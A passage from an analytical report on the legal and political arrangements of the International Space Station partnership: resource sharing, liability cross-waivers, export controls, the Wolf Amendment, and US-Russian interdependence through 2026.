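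Ferrazzani and Farand report that the partners have taken decisions "without a trace of dispute". They also point out that the United States' leading role lets it impose technical requirements, and their costs, on the other partners. The partners may therefore have avoided disputes partly because a smaller partner could gain little by starting one.

### How the partners share Columbus

Article 9 distinguishes laboratories and other places for experiments from the infrastructure that supports them, such as solar panels and the Canadian robotic arm. A partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share that goes to the partners providing infrastructure. ESA supplied the Columbus laboratory but relies on NASA for electricity and on NASA and Canada for other services, so it gives up almost half the room in Columbus.

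NASA and ESA agreed on separate percentages for sharing experiment space and for sharing the resources that experiments need. The resource percentages apply to what is left after station maintenance, and they exclude the Russian modules.

| Partner | Experiment space in Columbus | Power and crew time for research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Europe | 51% | 8.3% |
| Japan | 0% | 12.8% |
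| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Research time in Columbus therefore has no fixed split. Each partner gets a share of crew time across all the non-Russian modules and can use it in any of them, within an agreed annual plan. Suppose the crew has 100 hours a week for research. Europe gets 8.3 hours and the United States gets 76.6. If Europe spends all its hours in Columbus and the United States spends ten there, the United States will use more crew time in the European laboratory than Europe does. A partner that wants more time can buy or barter for it.

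These shares of crew time assumed a crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for the other partners. While the crew had three members, NASA and Russia were initially to split research time equally.

Russia keeps all the experiment space in its own modules and nearly all the resources it produces. Farand explains that this spared the partners an argument about how much Russia's contribution was worth compared with the rest of the station. Russia and the other partners compensate each other only for what one side provides to the other.

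### Paying in kind

Under Article 15, each partner pays for its own contributions and a fair share of the cost of running the station as a whole. The partners also agree to keep payments to each other to a minimum, through barter if necessary. Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, who worked on the agreements, explain in *Beyond the ISS* that politicians in several countries would have disliked sending money abroad.

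Europe gives up 49 per cent of its Columbus laboratory in exchange for the station's power and other infrastructure. In return for the laboratory's launch on the Shuttle, it built two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, and some laboratory equipment for NASA. Europe's spending went to European companies, and NASA got two modules without paying for them from its station budget. Each side only had to consider such an exchange fair, and Cline and colleagues stress that the partners did not try to match the values dollar for dollar.

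The four non-Russian partners split their common running costs in proportion to their resource shares. Europe owes 8.3 per cent, starting once Columbus is working in orbit. If the common costs came to $1 billion a year, Europe would owe $83 million, which it could cover by carrying cargo, supplying staff or relaying data. If the partners valued this work at $60 million, Europe would still owe $23 million.

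The station is expensive even with barter. Farand estimated in 1999 that operating and using Europe's part could take about 11 per cent of ESA's annual budget, with almost two-thirds of that going on operations. Article 15 makes the partners' financial promises subject to the availability of funds, so a parliament can refuse to pay without putting its government in breach. The government must only make its best efforts to get the money and warn the other partners of funding problems. If a partner stops doing its share of the work, the others can meet and may reduce its rights to use the station.

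France tested these limits on the day it signed by declaring that it would pay no more than it had originally committed. The European states spent much of the following year debating whether this counted as a formal reservation to the agreement. In the end, France contributed less to ESA's programme, and the partners outside Europe noticed no difference.

### Letting each partner define "peaceful purposes"

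The agreement reserves the station for "peaceful purposes" but doesn't define them. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense insisted on the right to do national security work in the American modules without other countries' approval. The United States interpreted "peaceful" as non-aggressive, which allows some military activity. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted an exclusively peaceful station with no military sponsorship. When Russia joined, it took much the same position as the United States.

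Under Article 9, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. The partners confirmed this in side letters on the days they signed the agreements, which the United States exchanged with each of the others in 1988, and which both the United States and Russia exchanged with Europe, Japan and Canada in 1998. ESA can therefore refuse a military experiment in its Columbus module, even in the space that belongs to NASA. But no partner can use the clause to withhold infrastructure. For example, Canada could not refuse to let an American experiment use its robotic arm on the grounds that the experiment was military.

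Cline and colleagues call this "constructive ambiguity" and recommend it for getting past a deadlock. It also avoids a problem from the talks on anti-satellite weapons, where each side suspected the other's civilian spacecraft. The station partners do not have to agree on what counts as military as long as they know who decides for each module. But the letters restrain very little, because they protect each partner's laboratory from uses it dislikes while leaving the United States and Russia free to apply their own looser standard in their own modules. They are a useful model for rivals who want to share a facility, but not for limiting each other's weapons.

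### The cross-waiver of liability

A cross-waiver is a promise by each partner not to sue the others for damage suffered in the joint work. Under Article 16, each partner bears its own losses. Without a cross-waiver, every partner would have to insure against damaging another's billion-dollar laboratory, and accidents would lead to lawsuits.

The waiver applies when both what causes the damage and what is damaged are involved in station activities, which include design, testing and launch as well as work in orbit. If a European cargo craft hit the Japanese laboratory, Japan could not claim against ESA, the company that made a faulty valve, or that company's employees. The waiver also covers claims under the Liability Convention, under which Japan would otherwise have to prove fault. Each partner must include the same waiver in its contracts with suppliers and users, who must include it in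 their contracts with subcontractors.

Article 16 leaves some claims open:

- claims by people who are injured, or by the families of people who die
- claims for damage that someone causes through wilful misconduct
- intellectual property claims
- claims between a partner and its own contractors
- claims for damage that results when a partner fails to pass the waiver on to its contractors or users

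The agreement does not bind outsiders or reduce their rights. If part of the station fell on a farm in a country outside the partnership, the Liability Convention would apply as usual, and the partners would consult on how to share the cost of compensation.

Russia accepted almost the same waiver before it became a partner, in a 1994 interim agreement between NASA and the Russian Space Agency. In the text that Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes, the waiver expressly covers negligence "of every degree and kind". It excludes disputes under contracts between the two agencies, so NASA could still make a claim over something it had bought from Russia.

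It is hard to see how the partners could have managed without a cross-waiver on a station that crews would occupy for decades. But Aoki goes slightly too far in arguing that no future international project in human spaceflight would be possible without one. The 1972 agreement behind the Apollo–Soyuz flight, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in 1975, had six short articles and no waiver, though the two craft stayed together for only about two days.

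### Disputes and withdrawal

The agreement does not set up a court. Under Article 23, disagreements go first to the agencies and then, at any partner's request, to governments. If talks fail, the partners concerned may choose conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but no partner can force another to accept. In 1988 Canada and the European states exchanged letters saying they were willing to arbitrate, but they did not repeat the exchange in 1998.

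Under Article 28, a state can formally withdraw by giving one year's notice, without stating a reason. The partners must then try to agree on terms that keep the station running. Some duties continue after withdrawal, including the cross-waiver and the protection of other partners' technical data.

Unlike the other partners, Canada must ensure that the United States can keep using the robotic arm if Canada withdraws. It must also hand over any drawings, software, spare parts and tools that the United States requests, and the United States must pay adequate compensation for any equipment transferred. Russia has no duty to keep its equipment available, although Article 1 describes Russian and American modules as the station's foundation. If either Russia or the United States left, the remaining partners would have to negotiate for the use of equipment that the station needs to survive.

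### What the negotiators would do differently

Cline and colleagues consider it a major oversight that the original agreements had no procedure for admitting new partners. The original partners hoped to bring Russia in with a few essential amendments, but the Russians asked for changes and the others then added their own. The talks took 15 rounds between April 1994 and December 1996, about as long as the original negotiation. The 1998 agreement still has no general procedure for admission, except for members of ESA. Its rules on additions to the station also favour existing partners. A partner that wants to add a module needs the agreement of the United States and of any other partner whose equipment it would affect.

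The negotiators also wrongly expected companies to pay for research in weightlessness. The commercial demand came from advertisers, sponsors and tourists instead. Cline and colleagues conclude that an agreement should set out a process for handling changes, since nobody can foresee them all.

Ferrazzani and Farand recommend setting up a group of legal experts early. Lawyers from the foreign ministries and space agencies drafted many of the articles together before the full delegations saw them. This made them familiar with each other's legal concepts, which the Russians picked up quickly after joining in 1993. As ESA's lawyers, Ferrazzani and Farand were likely to think well of lawyers' work, but they also admit that the agreement leaves a gap. NASA must be a party to every implementing arrangement, so deals between other agencies, such as ESA's 1996 agreement to supply Russia with a robotic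 arm, fall outside the three tiers. It is uncertain how far the station's general rules apply to such deals, although this has caused no serious trouble so far.

### Which clauses need a single physical object

The station is legally several objects but physically one, and some of the agreement's clauses work only because of this. ESA can keep military research out of Columbus because an experiment has to be inside the laboratory. Patent law can follow a module's registration because work on the station happens in a particular module. The use shares depend on scarcity, since two experiments cannot occupy the same rack or use the same hour of an astronaut's time. Cline and colleagues say adding partners is difficult for the same reason, because new partners would need a share of the limited room, power and crew time.

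A joint project to produce software, including an AI model, would lack most of these features. Every partner could keep a complete copy and use it without the others seeing how, so a right to refuse military uses would be very hard to enforce. If the partners trained the model in a shared computing centre, they could divide the computing time much as the station partners divide crew time, but that would not control what anyone did with the finished copies.

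Partners who work on separate equipment rather than a shared object could still use agreements in several tiers, interim arrangements, payment in kind and a chair who can break deadlocks. Such partners have already used the cross-waiver. In 1992 the United States and Russia applied a shorter version to visits between the Shuttle and the Russian station Mir, and Ferrazzani and Farand report that space agencies have regularly reused the 1988 clauses on liability and technical data in other fields. Aoki likewise regards the cross-waiver and the rule that each partner pays its own costs as established practice, but thinks that another project could reasonably choose different rules on registration, criminal jurisdiction and duration.

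The withdrawal clause is the part of the space station agreement most likely to mislead anyone who copies the text. It lets a partner leave with a year's notice, which is a weak commitment, but a departing partner would leave behind modules that it could hardly use alone. Partners without shared hardware would lose much less by leaving on the same terms.

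## How the station partners share work without sharing sensitive technology

Station modules exchange air, power and data, and a fault in one can endanger the crew in all of them, so the partners' engineers have to explain a good deal about their equipment to each other. Some of what they know would also help a missile designer, and the clauses on ownership and control do not stop one partner from learning how another's equipment works. The partners therefore agreed on what each must disclose and what it may withhold.

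### What partners must hand over

Article 19 of the station agreement, as published by the Government of Canada, requires each partner to transfer all technical data and goods that both sides of the transfer consider necessary for its space agency to do its share of the work. A supplier can therefore resist a request by disputing the need for it.

What a partner must reveal depends mainly on why the information is needed. Partners normally share data for interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. Interface data describe how two pieces of equipment connect, such as bolt positions or the voltage of a power line. Detailed designs, manufacturing methods and related software are more sensitive. The owner must still transfer them if another partner needs them for those purposes, but may restrict their use. For example, a partner supplying a battery would have to explain how hot it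 can get and what gases it might release, but usually not how to make the cells.

However, Article 19 does not require any transfer that would break a partner's own laws, including its export controls, which require permission to send sensitive goods or technical data abroad. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the United States joined through an executive agreement, which needs no vote in the Senate, so its negotiators had to keep the text consistent with existing American law. Because Article 19 defers to national law, Congress can reduce what the United States owes its partners by tightening export law, without anyone amending the agreement.

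Article 20 covers goods and data travelling to or from the station. If a Japanese experiment is launching from Florida, the United States must let it reach the launch site quickly, as far as American law permits. The article gives no right to send the same equipment anywhere else in the country.

### How partners restrict what they share

Article 19 provides for three kinds of restriction on data and goods. A supplier that wants to impose one must mark or otherwise identify the data or goods it covers.

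| Reason | What it can cover | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Data and goods | The recipient uses them only for its station duties and needs written permission for any other use or user |
| Commercial secrecy | Data | The same, with limits on copying and disclosure as well |
| Classified information | Data and goods | Both sides agree to the transfer, and the recipient protects the material at least as strictly as the supplier does |

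The receiving government must make sure its agency and contractors obey the markings. Canada's law, for example, prohibits anyone from knowingly passing on information that a supplier has claimed is confidential, unless the supplier consents in writing or an exception applies, such as an overriding need to protect public health. Suppliers also have to consider who will receive their information, because anything an agency gives to ESA goes to all 11 European partner states and to ESA's station contractors unless the agency specifies otherwise at the time.

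The article does not provide for inspections or penalties, so a supplier has to trust the other government to police its own companies. Engineers can also remember useful ideas from marked material, which is why withholding a design is still the safest way to protect it.

### Licences for meetings and parts

American law treats a conversation as an export if it reveals controlled technical data to a foreigner, even in Houston. The State Department controls military goods and services, including rockets. The Commerce Department controls most dual-use goods under looser rules, including the station's own hardware. Station work often involves both sets of rules because the hardware travels on rockets.

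A company usually needs a technical assistance agreement to give foreign engineers technical help covered by the military rules. This contract names the parties and describes what they may discuss. The foreign parties sign it, and the State Department must approve it, often with conditions.

If an American contractor wants to discuss a leaking valve with a Russian company, its staff first check that the agreement covers the valve and everyone who will attend the meeting, and then review their slides. If the agreement covers only how the valve operates, they cannot tell a Russian engineer how the contractor makes the seal. Sending the valve to Moscow for tests may require a separate export licence, and Russian officials have their own controls on anything that comes back.

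NASA can often rely on exemptions for government agencies, but contractors do much of the daily engineering. Under Article 19, exchanges between companies are mostly left to national law, and governments need only make their best efforts to handle requests quickly. In 2007 an independent task force that Congress had set up to review the station's safety warned that the restrictions on contractors had become dangerous. The other partners objected to signing technical assistance agreements, which they considered redundant because they had already accepted the station agreement. The task force wanted the State Department to exempt NASA's contractors so they could talk to the partners directly. Controls meant to protect American security were hindering the exchange of safety data that partners are supposed to share freely under Article 19.

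### A docking adapter from specification to delivery

Two builders can make docking ports that fit together while knowing little about each other's designs. For the Apollo–Soyuz docking of 1975, the Americans and Soviets agreed on the shape of the parts that touched, but each built their own mechanism. The American one absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulic cylinders, and the Soviet one used an electromechanical system.

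In 2010 the station partners published a docking standard on the same principle. It specifies the size of the docking ring, the three petals that guide the craft into line, the positions of the hooks that lock them together and the forces the joint must withstand. Designers can choose their own motors, shock absorbers and software. Because the standard is public, countries outside the partnership can also use it.

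The station's existing ports used an older Russian design, so NASA ordered adapters that would fit the old ports on one side and the new standard on the other. Boeing built them, and the Russian company Energia made their main structure. Energia needed the dimensions and loads for that structure, but not the control software of the American spacecraft that would dock there. Engineers also needed a spacecraft's mass, stiffness and approach speed to calculate whether the station could withstand a docking, and a company can supply those figures without handing over its drawings.

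NASA lost the first adapter in 2015, when the rocket carrying it broke up. A second reached the station in July 2016, and astronauts installed it the following month. In 2019 SpaceX's Crew Dragon docked with it, using a mechanism SpaceX had designed.

This works because builders can test a port from the outside by measuring the ring, loading the hooks until they fail and checking the seal for leaks. If a component's safety depends on something that outside tests cannot reveal, such as how its software behaves in rare conditions, the partners have to share more of the design or accept more risk.

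### The sale of rocket engines to India

Article 19 was meant to keep designs from spreading among the partners, and American officials hoped the partnership would also keep Russian designs from reaching other countries. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its missile and space engineers went months without pay. In late 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists who were trying to leave for North Korea.

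The first big dispute was over a sale to India. In 1991 the Soviet space export agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, together with the technology to make them. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, export guidelines that several governments had adopted in 1987 and that cover space rockets as well as missiles. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies.

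Indian officials suspected a commercial motive, and they had some grounds. Liquid hydrogen has to stay at about −253°C, so crews must fuel the rocket shortly before launch, which makes the engine a poor choice for a missile. American and European companies had also offered to sell India their own engines. But the wider American concern was reasonable, because if Russia ignored the guidelines for India, it might also ignore them for Iran.

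In July 1993 Russia agreed to sell India finished engines without the manufacturing technology. That September Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed agreements in Washington. Russia promised to follow the missile guidelines, which it formally joined in 1995, and the two governments planned a joint space station. NASA also agreed to pay Russia $400 million, mainly for Shuttle flights to the Russian station Mir. Many observers saw the payment partly as compensation for the lost technology sale.

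The settlement delayed India's engine technology but did not prevent it. India spent two decades developing a similar engine and first flew one successfully in January 2014.

### Whether station money kept expertise in Russia

Besides the Mir payments, NASA paid for the station's first module through a Boeing contract with Khrunichev, a Moscow company that had built intercontinental missiles. The contract gave Khrunichev's engineers a reason to stay, and there is no public evidence that large numbers of engineers left the main station contractors for Iran or North Korea.

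The best evidence that foreign money influences scientists' choices comes from outside the station. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for a 2005 article in *International Security*. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This supports the idea behind the station payments only indirectly, because the survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and those who won grants may have differed in other ways.

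The record of Russian exports is less encouraging. In 1998 and 1999 the United States imposed penalties on ten Russian organisations that it accused of helping Iran's missile or nuclear programmes. They included Glavkosmos, the agency from the Indian dispute, and several universities and research institutes. Few of these did much work on the station. NASA's money went mainly to a few large companies, and little of it reached the smaller organisations that held much of the expertise.

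The station's effect is also hard to separate from that of other business, because Western companies bought satellite launches and rocket engines from some of the same Russian firms during the 1990s. The station probably helped keep its own contractors' staff employed in Russia, but the claim that it stopped Russian missile expertise from spreading is much too strong.

### The Iran Nonproliferation Act and Soyuz seats

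Congress tried to use the payments as leverage. The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which passed both chambers without a vote against it, barred American agencies from making extra payments to Russia's space agency or its contractors for the station unless the president determined that Russia was working to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran. The space agency and the organisations under it also had to have a clean record for the previous year. The act made exceptions for the crew's safety and for some work already planned.

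Russia soon gained leverage of its own. In 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home, and the rest of the fleet stopped flying for more than two years. Astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, and Russia's obligation to give American crews free seats was due to end in 2006. The president had not made the determination, so Congress changed the law in 2005 to let NASA buy seats until 2012. It later extended the exemption several times.

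A partner can credibly threaten to stop paying only if it can do without what it is buying. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could send crews to the station only by buying seats on Russia's Soyuz until 2020. The price of a seat rose from about $21 million in 2006 to about $90 million in 2020. In effect, the United States gave up its main economic penalty against Russia to keep its astronauts on the station.

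### From the Cox report to the Wolf Amendment

China's experience was different. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and after launches failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded, in a report whose public version appeared in May 1999, that the engineers' advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also help China's missiles. Hughes and Loral later paid civil penalties. Academics at Stanford criticised the report for drawing conclusions that its evidence did not support.

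The case shows why sharing safety data can be risky. The engineers were explaining why a rocket had failed, which partners in a joint mission need to know, but learning to diagnose failures also helps people build better rockets. Article 19 manages this risk between partners who have already decided to trust each other to some extent, whereas Congress had no such trust in China.

In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter military export list. European manufacturers responded by selling satellites they advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched some of these satellites.

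The main legal barrier to cooperation between NASA and China dates from 2011, when Representative Frank Wolf added a condition to NASA's annual funding. The fiscal 2026 version, in the Congressional Record (2026), bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorises it. It also bars them from spending money to host official Chinese visitors at facilities that NASA owns or uses.

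NASA can make exceptions. After consulting the FBI, it must certify that the activity poses no risk of transferring technology or information that matters to national or economic security, and that it will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. It must notify Congress at least 30 days in advance. Cooperation can also go ahead without this certification if a new law authorizes it. In the foreword to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which the House Select Committee on China published in May 2026, Wolf incorrectly writes that cooperation needs both permission from Congress and certification by the FBI, which NASA only has to consult.

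The ban on cooperation covers only bilateral work, so NASA may join projects with China that include other countries. The amendment therefore does not expressly forbid Chinese membership of the station. But all the partners would have had to agree to admit China, so American opposition was enough to keep it out even before 2011.

### The amendment in 2026

Congress renewed the amendment for fiscal 2026 in a spending package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, but the temporary funding laws that Congress passes between annual budgets normally carry such conditions forward.

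The select committee thinks NASA has enforced the amendment badly. It counted fewer than 50 certifications since 2011 but found hundreds of scientific papers since 2015 that acknowledged NASA's support and appeared to involve bilateral work with Chinese institutions. Some of those institutions belong to China's defence research system. In 2024 the University of Delaware settled allegations that it had failed to disclose a professor's Chinese government affiliations on a NASA grant. The committee says the same professor was scientific lead for a Chinese radar satellite. *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) adds that NASA cooperated with the review and accepted that it needed to improve.

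The number of papers is a poor measure of how much sensitive technology leaked. The committee's search produced more than 2,000 papers, but some used only data that NASA gives to everyone. Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) adds that a researcher who did all the work in the United States and then took a job in China might list both employers on the paper without having broken any rule. The law firm also notes that NASA has counted Chinese universities as part of "China" since 2021, although the amendment does not directly support this. The firm advises research institutions, which have an interest in a narrow reading of the amendment, but both points are sound.

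The restrictions may soon spread far beyond space. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would effectively extend the ban to all federal research funding, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of *Washington Post* reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026 and does not need approval from Congress. The proposal drew nearly half a million comments, and about 88 per cent of the 50,000 that the *Post* analysed were negative. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, quotes a scientist who fears for "the whole future of high-energy physics", which depends on large international experiments.

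### Whether exclusion protected technology or created a rival

China now has its own permanently crewed station, Tiangong. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) attributes this to the Wolf Amendment. According to the article, Tiangong could become the only crewed outpost in Earth orbit if the International Space Station retires around 2030 before a commercial replacement is ready.

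China was planning a station long before the amendment became law, so the dates do not support the simple version of this claim. Its leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a station as the final stage, and formally approved the station itself in September 2010, seven months before the amendment became law. A small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, was launched in September 2011, too soon after the amendment to have been a response to it. Earlier American opposition may have strengthened China's resolve, but China wanted a station before anyone had clearly excluded it from the international one. Exclusion removed the main alternative to building its own. If China had been offered a module and a share of the crew time, it might have built a smaller station, or built one later.

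The claim that exclusion protected technology is also hard to prove. The committee's best argument is that China closely integrates its civilian and military space programmes. Markings under Article 19 protect technology only as far as the receiving government is willing to enforce them, and Beijing might have little reason to keep American designs from its armed forces. Chinese engineers would also have learned things from years of joint operations that licensing officers could not control.

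Even without the Wolf Amendment, export controls would have covered the most sensitive hardware and data. China also had other sources of expertise. In the 1990s it bought spacecraft equipment from Russia and sent two astronauts to train there. The United States could keep China out of the station, but it had less control over what China learned from Russia.

Excluding China probably protected more technology at first than it does now. The preamble to the station agreement justifies Russia's entry by its "unique experience and accomplishments" in human spaceflight, so the other partners gained expertise as well as sharing it. China first sent a person into orbit in 2003, and as a partner it would at first have learned much more than it taught. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) recounts that China has since built Tiangong and brought back the first soil samples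 from the far side of the Moon. American engineers now have more to learn from China, and the amendment makes it harder for them to learn it.

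## How the station partnership has survived political conflict

The United States has kept China out of the station but has remained Russia's partner through the annexation of Crimea, the invasion of Ukraine and a long dispute over air leaks. The partnership has lasted partly because of the station's design, in which neither the Russian nor the American half works properly without the other.

### What each side needs from the other

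Even at 400 kilometres there is enough air to slow the station, and it sinks by roughly two kilometres in a typical month. Raising a circular orbit of radius r by a small height h requires a change in speed of about Δv = vh/2r, where v is the orbital speed. For one kilometre this is about 0.57 metres per second, and speeding up the roughly 420-tonne station by that much burns about 80 kilograms of fuel. Zvezda, the Russian service module, and Russia's Progress cargo craft provide most of these boosts. According to Hackaday's *What happens if Russia shuts the door on their leaky ISS module* (2026), a Progress pushes from Zvezda's rear port so that the force runs along the station's centre line.

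The station also has to keep its antennas and solar panels pointing the right way. The American segment does this with four heavy spinning wheels called control moment gyroscopes. When motors tilt a wheel, the station turns, which uses electricity but no fuel. Together the wheels can store only about 19,000 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum. A steady twist of one newton-metre, less than it takes to open a jar, would use that up in a little over five hours. Controllers limit the buildup by flying the station at angles where the twists from air drag and gravity mostly cancel out. When the wheels still approach their limit, Russian thrusters fire to reset them.

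In return, the American solar arrays power both segments, as SpacePolicyOnline's *New Russian-American Crew Arrives at ISS* (2026) notes. The Russian modules' own smaller arrays cannot support normal operations. Each country also needs at least one of its own people aboard to run its equipment.

What each side could do without the other has changed as spacecraft came and went.

| Period | Craft that could carry crews | Craft that could raise the orbit |
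|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Soyuz, Shuttle | Zvezda, Progress, Shuttle |
| 2003–2005 | Soyuz | Zvezda, Progress |
| 2005–2011 | Soyuz, Shuttle | Zvezda, Progress, Shuttle, Europe's ATV from 2008 |
| 2011–2020 | Soyuz | Zvezda, Progress, ATV until 2015 |
| Since 2020 | Soyuz, Crew Dragon | Zvezda, Progress, the American Cygnus from 2022 and Cargo Dragon from 2024 |

NASA worried about this dependence from the start. Zvezda was more than two years late, and NASA had the US Naval Research Laboratory build a substitute propulsion module, which never flew, in case Zvezda never arrived. Today American craft could probably keep the station in orbit for a while, but NASA would still need a substitute for the Russian thrusters that reset the gyroscopes and help the station dodge debris. Russia could steer and boost its own segment but would be short of power. The United States has therefore become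 less dependent on Russia, while Russia's dependence on the United States has hardly changed.

Connected hardware also exposes each side to the other's mistakes. In July 2021, the thrusters of Nauka, a newly arrived Russian laboratory, fired by accident and turned the whole station about one and a half times. Controllers used other Russian thrusters to stop the rotation.

### From Columbia to Crimea

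After the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the partners cut the crew from three to two to save water and other supplies. Soyuz and Progress kept the station crewed and supplied until the Shuttle returned. The loss was a technical failure rather than a political crisis, but without a second transport system the partners would have had to leave the station empty.

Between 2011 and 2020, Soyuz was the only spacecraft that carried crews to the station. In October 2018, a Soyuz carrying an American and a Russian aborted about two minutes after launch. Both landed safely, but Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, stopped crewed launches while it investigated. The three people on the station had a Soyuz that was safe for only about 200 days in orbit, so a long investigation would have forced them to come home with nobody to replace them. Soyuz carried a crew again less than two months after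 the abort.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most contact with Russia but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, was under American sanctions and suggested that the United States send its astronauts up by trampoline. In May he said Russia would reject an American proposal to keep the station flying after 2020 and would stop selling rocket engines for American military launches.

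Russia carried out neither threat. It kept selling Soyuz seats and engines, and in February 2015 Roscosmos supported operating the station until 2024. But the threats gave Washington a reason to depend less on Russia. They strengthened the case for paying American companies to carry crews and persuaded Congress to phase out Russian engines on military launches.

### Threats and seat exchanges in 2022

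Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, three months after it destroyed one of its own satellites in a test whose debris endangered the station's crew. President Biden announced sanctions that he said would damage Russia's aerospace industry. Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, asked publicly who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended, and later said that normal relations could resume only once the sanctions were lifted. The daily work continued, and the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei came home on a Soyuz at the end of March, as planned.

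On 15 July President Putin removed Rogozin, and the same day the two agencies announced a seat exchange. Russians would fly on American spacecraft and Americans on Soyuz, with neither side paying the other. The exchange means that if one country's spacecraft stopped flying, the other's could still bring up someone trained to run each segment.

Eleven days later Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Scientific American's *Russia Plans to Leave the International Space Station after 2024* listed what Russia's partners would have to replace, including ground communications through Moscow and a way to maintain the station's altitude. The retired astronaut Scott Kelly dismissed the announcement as "vague, open-ended bluster". He was right, as Russia agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028.

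A spacecraft failure soon tested the exchange. In December 2022 a docked Soyuz lost its coolant, leaving two Russians and the American Frank Rubio without a safe way home. The crew moved Rubio's seat liner into a Crew Dragon as an emergency measure, and Russia sent an empty Soyuz to replace the damaged one. Rubio's mission, planned for six months, lasted 371 days. The agencies have renewed the exchange several times, most recently in November 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

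### The leaking tunnel

The longest dispute has been about engineering. In September 2019 air began leaking from the PrK, a short tunnel between Zvezda and its rear docking port. Roscosmos has applied sealants and kept the tunnel shut except when cosmonauts are moving cargo. American engineers worry that the tunnel could break apart suddenly, but Russian engineers consider this unrealistic. In August 2024 the leak was at the highest level on NASA's risk scale, according to *An air leak in the Russian ISS module continues after failed repairs*, an article on a Ukrainian government website.

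The two agencies have managed the risk without agreeing on how large it is. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew closes a hatch between the Russian and American segments, and each side's crew members stay in their own segment. In August 2025 the agencies signed a protocol on lowering the tunnel's pressure when it is not in use. But in April 2026 Bob Cabana, who chairs NASA's advisory committee on the station, said that NASA still thought the tunnel spent too long under pressure, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*.

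In May 2026, NASA told Congress that the air leaks in a tunnel in the station's Russian segment had stopped. In the first week of June, Roscosmos found that the tunnel was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day and prepared to cut a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA thought the cutting might endanger the structure, so on 5 June it ordered five of the seven crew members into the docked Crew Dragon while two cosmonauts stayed out to do the work. One of the five was a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had flown up on the Dragon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* (2026). About two hours later, NASA announced that Roscosmos had postponed the repair and the crew was going back to work.

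Accounts differ on how serious this was. Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*, suggests that the order may have come from a misunderstanding between the two control centres. Gizmodo's *Russia might be ready to give up on leaky ISS module*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the order made Russia back down. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Billings that stored air could easily replace what was leaking. But he also said it was "unlikely but not impossible" that a crack would suddenly grow and destroy the station.

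The station agreement gives NASA the lead on safety. But if Gizmodo's account is right, Roscosmos changed its mind because it saw NASA moving people out, not because of any formal ruling.

Gizmodo reports that Russia later told NASA it would close the tunnel for good, though the two agencies were still discussing a solution in July. If the tunnel closes, the Russian segment will lose one of its four docking ports. The closure might also upset the balance between the partners, because the tunnel sits behind the port from which Progress pushes the station. According to Hackaday, some people suspect that years of pushing helped to cause the cracks. If the agencies decide that the structure can no longer take the strain, American craft will have to do much more of the pushing.

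### An end date that keeps moving

In July 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, the new head of Roscosmos, agreed with NASA's acting administrator to use the station until 2028 and work until 2030 on bringing it down, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. On 14 July 2026, just after meeting NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, Bakanov announced that joint operation would run through 2030. NASA issued no statement, but it told SpacePolicyOnline that Bakanov's "account is correct" (*Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, 2026). The other partners had all accepted the 2030 date by 2023.

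The announcement overstated how firm the commitment was. Bakanov said that the two sides had agreed "in principle" and that it was too early to say when they would sign a legal agreement, according to Behind the Black's *Russia agrees to extend ISS partnership through 2030*. In September he said there was still no final agreement.

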